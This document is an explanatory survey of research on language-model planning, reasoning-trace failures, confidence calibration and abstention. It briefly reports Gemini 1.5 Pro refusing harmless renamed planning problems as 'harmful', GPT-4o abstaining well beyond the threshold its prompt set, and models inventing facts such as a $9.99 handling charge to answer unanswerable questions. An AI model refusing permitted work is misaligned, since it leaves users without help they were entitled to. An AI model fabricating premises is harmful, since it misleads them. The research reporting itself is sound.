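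A model can fail here in three ways:

- It makes a poor plan. It decides to stack B on C straight away, which leaves A stuck at the bottom.
- It makes a good plan but executes it badly. It intends to free A first, but leaves that move out of its list.
- It makes a poor plan and never revises it. After stacking B on C it sees that A is stuck, but it carries on instead of taking B off again.

All three failures can produce the same list of actions: stack B on C, then stack A on B. Software will reject the second action because C is still on A, but the rejection doesn't show which failure was responsible.

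To find out whether a model relies on the everyday meaning of the names, testers replace them with random strings:

| | Original | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | on(C, A) | qz7(zr, kf) |
| Goal | on(A, B), on(B, C) | qz7(kf, wt), qz7(wt, zr) |
| Action 1 | to-table(C) | vx2(zr) |
| Action 2 | stack(B, C) | hm5(wt, zr) |
| Action 3 | stack(A, B) | hm5(kf, wt) |

The names are changed consistently throughout the rules for each action, so a solution to one version, once renamed, also solves the other. This obfuscation makes no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches for a plan by applying the rules. If a model consistently does worse after the change, it was getting some help from the original names.

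### Early failures

Between 2022 and 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University used tests like this to argue that language models could not plan. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, gave ordinary models 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. With changed names, no model solved even 5%. (Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the renamed problems, claiming that it would be harmful.)

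o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the problems with normal names and 52.8% with changed ones. With random strings it solved 37.3%, although that version also used formal notation instead of plain English, which may explain part of the drop. Length was a separate weakness. On 110 problems with normal names that needed at least 20 moves, o1-preview solved only 23.6%. It also wrote out a full plan for 54 of 100 problems that had no solution. A classical planner solved all 600 of the original problems in about 0.12 seconds each.

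### New tasks from a planning competition

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* and later revised it to include a model from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include stacking blocks, running an elevator, and making sandwiches for children with allergies. Some tasks involve up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

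Each model got one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained the formal rules, the task, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. A validation program checked every plan, and valid plans of any length counted. For comparison, three classical planners had 30 minutes per task. Two of them, Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, had won tracks of the 2023 competition, and the third, LAMA, is a common baseline.

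| | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 | 0 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 0 |

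Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three classical planners with normal names and still came within three tasks of the best one with random names. So the older claim that language models can't plan is out of date, at least for problems where any valid plan will do.

The totals don't show how much results differed between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 sandwich tasks, compared with 31 for the best planner, but only 16 of the tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, compared with 34. The models did especially well where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. In the block tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and rebuilt the towers from scratch, which is reliable but can waste many moves. The longest valid plan, which GPT-5 produced for an elevator task, had 1,729 steps.

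Renaming clearly hurt GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which solved fewer tasks in all eight domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks overall, but this may be due to chance, because results from a single attempt vary. Some scores rose after renaming. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41 tasks instead of 31 in a domain about collecting spanners.

Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have solved some renamed tasks by recognising a familiar puzzle and recalling how to solve it, but that can't explain why it did so well in the domains it didn't recognise. Its traces show that it consistently recognised four domains: stacking blocks, painting floor tiles, delivering packages, and Sokoban, in which an agent pushes boxes around a grid. It never recognised the other four. After renaming, its total fell from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the unrecognised ones.

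Gemini 3.1 Pro's stability came with substantially longer reasoning on the renamed tasks, which sometimes reached the model's limit of 65,536 tokens. Rodionov and colleagues found almost the reverse with irrelevant context, where models wrote less and lost accuracy. Random names make a problem harder for a model to read, and Gemini apparently reasoned longer in response.

### The same puzzle in another layout

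Changing the layout of a puzzle can matter more than changing the names. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six types of grid puzzle. In Bridges, the player connects numbered islands so that each has as many bridges as its number and all the islands are linked. In Undead, the player places monsters among mirrors so that the number visible from each edge matches a clue.

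The puzzles normally appeared as grids of text characters. A single token can span parts of neighbouring cells, so rows of equal width can have different numbers of tokens. The researchers therefore rewrote the same puzzles as integers separated by commas, which keeps the cells aligned. Gemini 3 Flash's score on Bridges rose from 58.0% to 95.3%, and DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 74.0% to 91.3%. But on Undead, DeepSeek's score fell from 44.0% to 18.0%.

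These effects are large for a change that leaves every rule and clue intact, so performance on these puzzles is fragile in the strict sense. But the cause may not be poor planning, since a model that misreads where an island is will fail even with a perfect strategy. Formal planning tasks avoid this problem because they list every fact about the starting state.

### Long chains of dependent steps

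Longer tasks give a model more chances to make a mistake. Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025), in *seqBench*, measured this with mazes described in sentences such as "Room A1 and B1 are connected by an open door." Some doors are locked, so the model has to fetch the right keys on the way. Success fell roughly exponentially with the length of the shortest solution:

*P*(*L*) = *e*^(−*L* ÷ *L*₀)

- *P*(*L*) is the share of attempts that succeed when the solution takes *L* actions.
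- *L*₀ is the length at which success falls to about 37%, and each model has its own value.

*L*₀ ranged from 1.6 for Llama-3.2-3B to 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Gemini, the formula gives 79% success on 20-step mazes and 39% on 80-step ones. A model with an independent 98.8% chance of getting each step right would produce the same curve. GPT-5 showed the same pattern of decline in a later test. The scoring counts an answer with an unnecessary detour as a failure, even if it reaches the goal.

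Ramezanali and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash was substantially more likely to make a mistake at step 5 of a maze when the whole path was longer. With a constant error rate, the length of the path would make no difference at that step. The researchers suggest that the expected complexity of a task affects reasoning from the start. If so, long tasks weaken the plan as well as its execution.

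The evidence for this comes from only one model and doesn't fit the exponential curve well. If early steps also became riskier as paths grew, success should fall faster than the formula predicts. Another possibility is that the model skips part of a long route. Llama 4 Maverick seldom listed wrong actions, but it left out more of the necessary ones as paths grew. Gemini also sometimes left out necessary actions, such as collecting a key. An omission near the start would show up as an early error.

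Irrelevant facts also greatly reduced success. On mazes with 40 to 60 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate fell from over 70% to about 20% when the description contained as many distracting facts as useful ones. Its responses stayed about the same length. The distracting facts described plausible doors and keys, so they were much harder to dismiss than plainly unrelated text, such as a Shakespeare play.

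### Step count and context length

A long task usually also means a long context, so either could cause the decline. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate them with nine older models that were not trained mainly for reasoning. Three of the tasks required the model to apply a sequence of instructions, such as updating account balances or editing a string. Mittal gave the same instructions in three ways and measured how the odds of success (successes divided by failures) changed each time the number of steps doubled:

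| How the model received the steps | Change in the odds with each doubling |
|---|---|
| One per turn, with the full history | −36% |
| One per turn, with a shortened history | −50% |
| All in one message | −33% |

Mittal attributes the decline to the number of dependent steps rather than the length of the context, because shortening the history made the decline steeper.

This goes somewhat too far. The shortened history left out some of the model's earlier work, which later steps may have needed. The longest tasks had only 32 steps, so their contexts were probably far shorter than the 30,000 tokens at which Du and colleagues found large losses. The results show that models can fail on long chains without a very long context, but not that long contexts are harmless. Removing old text did help when Cao and Xie tried it on a list of independent multiplications.

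In the fourth task, a simple agent task, the model followed a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, but with sixteen, the best model succeeded only 33% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B scored 100% at two and four links, 87% at eight and 13% at sixteen. If its error rate per link were constant, 87% at eight links would imply about 76% at sixteen, far above the 13% it scored.

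Some of these failures do not concern reasoning. In 21% of all runs, the model at some point wrote something the software could not read as a valid action. The four tasks also required little planning, because either the instructions or the chain determined the next step. They mainly tested whether a model could keep executing a simple procedure. Newer models can sustain much longer sequences. GPT-5 produced a 1,729-step plan, although in a domain with highly repetitive actions.

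### Where reasoning first goes wrong

If early mistakes are hard to undo, a long trace may fail because of a mistake in its first few paragraphs. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, looked for the point where reasoning first becomes invalid. They split traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on competition mathematics into paragraphs and had Gemini 3 Pro mark each as valid or invalid, with some human verification. Over 85% of the switches from valid to invalid reasoning occurred in the first 30% of the trace.

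This figure partly reflects how long failed traces are. After a mistake, the model often continued for many more paragraphs that were consistent with the mistake but did not lead to a solution. A mistake in paragraph 20 is halfway through a 40-paragraph trace but in the first fifth of a 100-paragraph one.

Zhu and colleagues also resampled from the last valid paragraph before each mistake. In more than 20% of failed traces, at least one new continuation reached the right answer. The other problems may have been too hard for such a small model, or may have needed more attempts.

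They then built a method that intervenes when the model is unusually uncertain at the start of a paragraph. It tries three short continuations, including ones that start with "Wait," and "Let me reconsider:", and keeps the one with the least uncertainty. Across eight tests, it raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average accuracy from 51.3% to 59.8%. The method also ends the reasoning if the model writes "Wait" in the last fifth of its 10,000-token allowance. Without that rule, accuracy was 53.0%. Most of the gain therefore depended on finishing in time, so the result is weak evidence that the method repairs early mistakes.

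### Starting from a flawed first step

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied somewhat larger models on 60 competition problems. They treated everything before the model's first "Alternatively" as its first step and made the model answer at that point. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, final accuracy was 40% lower on average when this early answer was wrong. The gap was 43% on the hardest group of problems and 33% on the easiest, so differences in difficulty probably don't explain the whole gap. But this is still a correlation, and a "first step" defined this way can contain a whole attempt at the problem.

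The researchers also altered the first step directly. They took a correct written solution, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and placed the rest at the start of the trace, followed by "Alternatively". In a second version, they changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer 94.8% of the time with the correct version and 28.5% with the altered one. Qwen3-8B did so 71.4% and 37.0% of the time, respectively.

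These losses are large, but the altered text is a nearly complete solution with a sound approach and a wrong result, so it is not really a bad beginning. The models failed to recheck that result, much as they did when Yang and colleagues inserted full-length incorrect solutions.

More realistic openings did less harm. Liao and colleagues collected 53 hard questions, each with a wrong first step written by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. These steps averaged 1,355 tokens, and the study kept only those from which neither that model nor a 14B version recovered. Most of the eight models tested lost only 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points, or about two to six questions, compared with being given no first step. Qwen3-235B-A22B, which had the best score at 47.2%, did not lose any points.

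### Committing too early

Grid puzzles allow a cleaner test because a solver can identify exactly which moves are wrong. Maniparambil and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3.2 roughly the first 15% of a correct solution and asked it to continue. They then replaced this opening with a path that was wrong from the very first move, but had not yet obviously broken any rule. For each type of puzzle, they used 100 puzzles at each level of difficulty, so the last column covers 300:

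| Puzzles solved | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges, correct opening | 91.7% | 82.0% | 32.0% | 66.2% |
| Bridges, wrong opening | 93.9% | 43.0% | 8.0% | 45.4% |
| Undead, correct opening | 81.0% | 44.0% | 9.0% | 44.7% |
| Undead, wrong opening | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

The wrong opening did no harm on easy Bridges puzzles, so the model can abandon a bad start when there are few alternatives to consider. On medium puzzles, the wrong opening cut the score almost in half. By contrast, von Recum and colleagues found that models recovered almost perfectly from single wrong steps on mathematics problems the models had already solved. In the Bridges puzzles, the wrong moves are consistent with each other, and the contradiction appears only later.

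A correct opening might have helped the model, in which case replacing it with wrong moves would lower the score even if those moves did no harm. This seems unlikely, because DeepSeek did no better with a correct opening than from scratch on similar puzzles (on Bridges, 66.2% with the opening and 74.0% from scratch). A more serious concern is that a model asked to continue a partial solution may reasonably assume the work so far is correct, whereas it might abandon a bad start of its own more quickly. The experiment also covered only one model.

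Maniparambil and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label the errors in 455 of DeepSeek's failed traces, and found that an error's frequency did not reliably indicate how much harm it did. Premature commitment appeared in 32% of the traces. Repeatedly going over the same reasoning appeared in 33%, but inserting it had no significant effect. Moves that broke the puzzle's rules appeared in only 4%, yet inserting a single one cut scores by about 11 percentage points on both puzzles. The model tended to build on an illegal move without checking it against the rules.

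Telling the model to plan or backtrack did not help. The researchers tried nine changes to the prompt on 100 Bridges puzzles, including instructions, worked examples and demonstrations of recovering from a mistake. The best scored 61%, against 60% for the original prompt. On the hard puzzles, an instruction to plan lowered the score from 40% to 30%, and an instruction to correct mistakes lowered it to 24%. With only 50 hard puzzles, any one of these drops could be chance, but eight of the nine changes lowered the score. General advice to look for mistakes also did little in Yang's experiments.

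### Separating the plan from its execution

The tests differ in which of the three failures they can detect:

| Test | What it can detect | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying the final plan (Corrêa, Valmeekam, Ramezanali) | That the plan fails | Whether the plan was poor, badly executed or never revised |
| Giving fixed instructions one by one (Mittal) | Bad execution | Whether the model can choose a good plan |
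| Finding the first invalid paragraph (Zhu) | Where the reasoning breaks down | Whether the fault lies in the plan or its execution |
| Changing the result of a sound solution (Liao) | Failure to recheck a result | Whether the model would revise a bad plan |
| Supplying a wrong opening (Maniparambil) | Failure to revise a bad start | How often the model would start that way itself |

The clearest separation of planning from execution is in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models* by Li, Song and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to write out a complete search in a simple symbolic language, followed by a plan. A program could then replay every step of the search and test the plan separately.

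In one problem, the model has one unit each of A, B and C and needs a G. It can turn A and B into D, and then C and D into G. It can also turn D into E, and then C and E into G. Both routes end in the same state, a single G. The model should record that state as new the first time and as a duplicate the second time. Otherwise its record of what it has explored becomes wrong.

Li and colleagues replayed 24,000 responses and found 5,318 that contained an error. In 92% of these, the first error was in recording a new or duplicate state. Usually the model had applied the right rule but mislabeled a new state as a duplicate or a duplicate as new. In only 63 responses was the first error choosing the wrong state to explore next. In another 218, the search was correct but the final plan was wrong, nearly always because it used more resources than were available.

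These models sometimes lost track of the state but seldom of their strategy. This does not show that reasoning models in general plan better than they execute, because training had taught these models two fixed search methods, so they never had to invent a strategy. They also had far more opportunities to mislabel a state than to write a wrong final plan. The final plan had the highest error rate per opportunity, at 1.2% compared with less than 0.3% for recording a state, although one plan contains several steps.

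The models could evidently complete many of their failed searches once a single error in their record was corrected. Li and colleagues took 767 failures in which the model had confused new and duplicate states, and let it continue from just before the error. It succeeded 16.5% of the time without help, 45.4% when given the correct step, and 44.5% when told only whether the state was new or a duplicate.

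Keeping an accurate record also seems to help in Bridges. Maniparambil and colleagues gave DeepSeek a tool that tracked the board and reported how many bridges each island still needed, along with other tools that listed legal moves and connected islands. None of the tools recommended a move. The score on hard puzzles rose from 40% to 50%, a difference of only five puzzles out of 50. When the tools could only make moves and redraw the grid, the score fell to 26%. The redrawn grid was not enough, probably because the model still had to work out the remaining constraints from it.

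Li and colleagues extended their approach to ordinary written reasoning, using Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. GPT-6 Astra located 3,197 errors in failed traces, and they then asked the models about each faulty step as a separate question, four times. The model got the isolated question wrong in at least two of the four attempts in only 15.6% of cases. Most of the errors were therefore slips on steps that the model could usually get right, although GPT-6 Astra may have identified the wrong step in some cases.

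How much correcting a repeatable error helped depended on the rest of the problem. On GPQA-Diamond, correcting a single step raised Qwen's success rate from 17.1% to 41.5% across 41 cases. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, the same kind of correction raised it only from 5.1% to 5.9%, because the model usually ran into another difficulty later.

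## Stated confidence and declining to answer

Models often make mistakes on steps they can usually get right, so a user who sees only the final answer needs some sign of when to doubt it. When a model expresses doubt in its reasoning trace, it could give that sign by stating a suitably low confidence or declining to answer, but often it does neither.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. Suppose that model A answers 100 questions:

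| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 55% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = sum over all groups *m* of (*nₘ* ÷ *n*) × |*accₘ* − *confₘ*|

- *nₘ* is the number of answers in group *m*, and *n* is the total.
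- *accₘ* is the share of answers in the group that are right.
- *confₘ* is the average stated confidence in the group.

For model A this is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13.

Suppose model B also gets 68 of the 100 questions right, but states 68% confidence every time. Its ECE is 0, yet its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to trust. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (discrimination). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model B scores 0.5, which is chance, and model A scores 0.65. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and it depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is about 0.22 for both models because A's better discrimination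 offsets its overconfidence.

### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

Reasoning models usually do better than ordinary ones on all three measures, as Yoon, Kim and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025). They compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts of the same size, about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets and chose one of ten confidence levels. The reasoning model did better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. (Two of the six reasoning models have identical published scores, which may be a copying error, so the exact count is uncertain.)

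Better accuracy does not explain the result. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and its ordinary counterpart both got about 72% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA right, but R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary model. The ordinary model stated 85% or 95% confidence for more than 80% of the questions.

To find out which parts of the trace helped, Yoon and colleagues removed them one at a time and asked R1-Distill-Qwen-32B for its answer and confidence again. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed between 70% and 73%:

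| What the model had in its trace | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| No reasoning about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| No hedging phrases such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace at all | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Backtracking and considering alternatives evidently mattered most. Without hedging phrases, the model became overconfident, but its stated confidence got better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It nearly always stated either 95% or 65%, and its answers were usually right at 95% and usually wrong at 65%.

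The edited traces without alternatives contained only material that supported the final answer, so higher confidence was a reasonable response to them. The experiment still suggests that suppressing checks damages calibration. Irrelevant context may therefore harm calibration in two ways, since it raises confidence directly and removes reasoning that would have corrected it.

### More reasoning, and rereading the trace

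Reasoning models do better than ordinary models, but they can still be poorly calibrated. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2026), Mei, Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five sets of questions. On two older sets, the models got over 90% right and their high confidence was justified. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, they got less than 40% right but still typically stated confidence above 85%.

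This is compatible with Yoon's findings, because Mei and colleagues did not test ordinary models for comparison. Yoon's reasoning models were also less well calibrated on harder questions. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's ECE rose from 0.042 on TriviaQA to 0.195 on a set where it answered 49% of questions correctly.

Mei and colleagues then varied the amount of reasoning in Claude and o3-mini. They conclude in the abstract that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, but their results are mixed. On GPQA, raising the effort from low to high increased accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy barely rose and ECE increased. More reasoning therefore seems to improve calibration when it helps the model find the answer, and to worsen it when the model lacks the necessary fact.

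On questions the models got wrong at every level of effort, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. This test is harsh because any increase in confidence on these questions counts as an error, so even a model that sensibly became more confident as it reasoned would look worse.

Rereading the trace had mixed effects too. Mei and colleagues gave the question, trace and answer to a fresh session of the model and asked for a new confidence rating, without letting it change the answer. One prompt was neutral. In two others, they asked the model to look for flaws, and in one of these they also hid the original rating. On average across three difficult question sets, the neutral prompt slightly raised ECE and the two flaw-finding prompts lowered it.

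Across the difficult sets, rereading made o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 better calibrated and Claude worse. In one chemistry problem that both o3-mini and Claude answered incorrectly, o3-mini's confidence fell from 95% to 75% when the prompt asked for flaws, while Claude found no significant flaw and its confidence rose from 90% to 95%.

Asking a model for flaws might lower its confidence in every answer. That would reduce ECE in an overconfident model without helping it distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Mei and colleagues did not report a measure such as AUROC that could rule this out.

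### From confidence to declining

A model could estimate its confidence well and still not use that estimate when deciding whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in four phases, using four ordinary models and 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options each.

In phase 1, the models had to choose an option. GPT-4o chose correctly 63.7% of the time. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probability it gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. This confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o but only 0.62 for Gemma 3 27B.

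Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. It gave 337 fewer right answers and 229 fewer wrong ones than in phase 1. Its confidence in phase 1 was about ten times as strong a predictor of abstaining as the question's difficulty or wording. It abstained half the time at 77% confidence, so 77% was its implicit threshold. The threshold was soft, since a 10-point rise in confidence made abstaining only about 12 points less likely.

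Phase 3 steered Gemma to test whether confidence causally affects abstention. Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that the steered signal controls abstention, but it is less clear that the signal is purely confidence. The steering vector came from comparing cases where the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with cases where it barely did, so it may partly represent the choice to abstain.

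In phase 4, the prompt set the threshold, for example by telling the model to answer only if it was more than 60% confident. Higher thresholds led to more abstention, but GPT-4o was much too cautious. Leaving aside a small effect of difficulty, the fitted rule for the threshold at which it abstained half the time was:

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence, this gives about 46%, so the model was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was far above the required level.

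Gemma's behaviour in this phase was also fragile. With GPT-4o's prompt, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

In all four models, confidence stated in words also helped predict when the model would decline to answer, even though it was worse at predicting whether the model was right. This fits the evidence for an internal confidence signal that carries more information than the answer probabilities.

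### Missing and false premises

Some questions can't be answered by reasoning longer. If a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, nobody can work out the dose without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025), the source of this example, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These questions lacked information, rested on false premises, or had unknown, outdated or subjective answers. A response counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem.

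Two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They also abstained less on mathematics, their speciality. Giving s1.1-32B more tokens for reasoning improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but it abstained as often as before or less. The reasoning traces often contained doubts that the final answers left out. Questions with false premises were a partial exception, as o1 did better than GPT-4o on two sets of them, though not overall.

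These results come from only two pairs of models, which had to answer after 4,000 tokens of reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs from six model families with a limit of 10,000 tokens and found a similar pattern. Relative to their ability to answer, the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than the ordinary ones, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. They typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of the trace and then kept reasoning.

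*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) describes two ways models mishandle unanswerable problems. One problem was to evaluate (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 − 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3), with ⊗ left undefined. The model's output repeatedly noted that information might be missing, but the model never stopped looking for a definition. In another problem, a model invented a $9.99 handling charge to calculate an answer.

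When Liu and colleagues interrupted such traces and asked why the question was unanswerable, the models often explained correctly. That request gives away the fact that the question is unanswerable, so it is weak evidence that the models already knew. Better evidence comes from probes, which could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions with over 80% accuracy in most models by the end of the trace. Liu and colleagues then used the models' internal activity to decide when to intervene and encourage them to abstain:

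| | Abstained on unanswerable problems | With intervention | Solved answerable problems | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

The models could therefore decline to answer far more often with little loss elsewhere. As with checking, they often had the relevant information but did not act on it.

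Newer models abstain at such different rates that a general claim about reasoning models and abstention no longer holds. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), Wilcox, Gao and colleagues gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time, three Claude models 36 to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%.

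Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points). Frequent abstention is therefore weak evidence that a model has detected a missing answer. But these questions are obscure, and a model that lacks the relevant fact can't determine whether the right option is present. Abstaining may therefore be sensible in both conditions, although the benchmark counts it as a mistake when the right answer is present.

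### Rewards for guessing

Training that rewards only correct final answers gives a model no reason to abstain. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2, so guessing always beats abstaining. If a wrong answer costs *w* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of:

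*p* − (1 − *p*) × *w*

This is above 0 only if *p* is greater than *w* ÷ (1 + *w*). The model should answer when it is more than 50% confident if the penalty is 1 point, and when it is more than 75% confident if the penalty is 3 points. GPT-4o's implicit threshold of 77% corresponds to a penalty of about 3.3 points.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct answers caused the decline in abstention. They tested versions of Tülu 3, an open model, saved at different stages of training. Abstention fell after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, but on questions with missing context, the sharpest drop came earlier, when the model was learning from example responses. So rewards can't be the only cause, and a lack of unanswerable questions in the training examples probably contributes too.

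A reward can also include stated confidence. One option is to give 1 point for a right answer and subtract the squared difference between confidence and outcome. If an answer has a 20% chance of being right, the expected reward is:

- with 95% stated confidence: 0.2 − (0.2 × 0.05² + 0.8 × 0.95²) = −0.52
- with 20% stated confidence: 0.2 − (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2²) = 0.04

For any given answer, the model does best by stating the true probability that it is correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) pursues this general idea, and *Can You Trust What I Think?* (Xu, 2026) cites that paper as an example of training models to reason about their own uncertainty.

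Other experiments reward abstention without requiring a numerical confidence. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded correct outcomes and penalised reasoning that continued after the model had established whether information was missing. In four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average and traces became 44% shorter, while the models kept their ability to answer ordinary questions. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller on others.

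Refusing is not always the most helpful response. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) describes a reward for asking for a missing premise, giving an answer that depends on it, or abstaining. The reward improved responses to unanswerable questions in several model families, while performance on ordinary problems remained competitive. The tests covered only a single reply, so they do not show whether the models would use the missing information if given it.

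### Uncertainty along the trace

A model's trace may contain doubts that its final answer leaves out. Xu labelled the certainty of statements in traces that DeepSeek's distilled models wrote while composing biographies. In models with at least 8 billion parameters, statements made with high certainty were more likely to be true. But the models included speculative facts in the finished biography only slightly less often than confident ones, and did not necessarily keep the hedging. These results are preliminary.

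A model's uncertainty at each token is another source of evidence besides its wording. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues measured this in five small models, for example by how widely they spread probability over possible next tokens. They summarised each trace by its average uncertainty near the beginning, middle and end, and by the slope and straightness of the trend. A simple classifier then used these features to predict whether the final answer was right.

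| AUROC for predicting a right answer | School arithmetic | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.550 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.519 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.786 | 0.672 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.657 |

Uncertainty therefore predicts errors fairly well in arithmetic, but much less reliably in logic. For Qwen 3, the method did no better in arithmetic than an existing measure that ignores how uncertainty changes over time. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model and test, so it is unclear whether one classifier would work on unfamiliar problems.

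The classifier reached an AUROC of up to 0.801 in arithmetic using only the first 300 tokens. A developer could use this to stop a bad attempt early, although 300 tokens may be most of a solution to a school problem. The classifier might also be detecting hard questions rather than mistakes the model has already made.

In one example, Qwen 3 correctly found that two events had probabilities of 50% and 25%, and then had to say how much more likely the first was. It answered with the ratio, 200%, when the expected answer was the difference, 25%. One measure of uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times its surrounding average where the model chose the ratio. But the largest peaks came at the start of the trace and at the heading before the final answer, so a peak alone is not enough to locate an error.

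## What fragile checking means for trusting a model's reasoning

Most people who rely on a reasoning model can't see its activations or token probabilities. At best they can read its trace. An answer can be unreliable even if the trace contains checks, and the model may have been uncertain even if the trace shows no doubt. A model that checked its work in a benchmark also may not do so in use.

### Faithfulness and robustness

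A trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A model can be robust, the opposite of fragile, without producing faithful traces, and vice versa.

If a model stops right after its first answer because a long play came before the problem, its trace contains no check, and the model did none. The trace may be faithful even though the problem needed a check. Another model may settle on an answer immediately and then write several paragraphs of checks that could not have changed it. If it did this in every context, the habit would be robust, but the trace would be unfaithful because it makes a settled question look open.

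Nobody can yet read a model's full computation, so researchers measure faithfulness indirectly, and their results depend a lot on the method.

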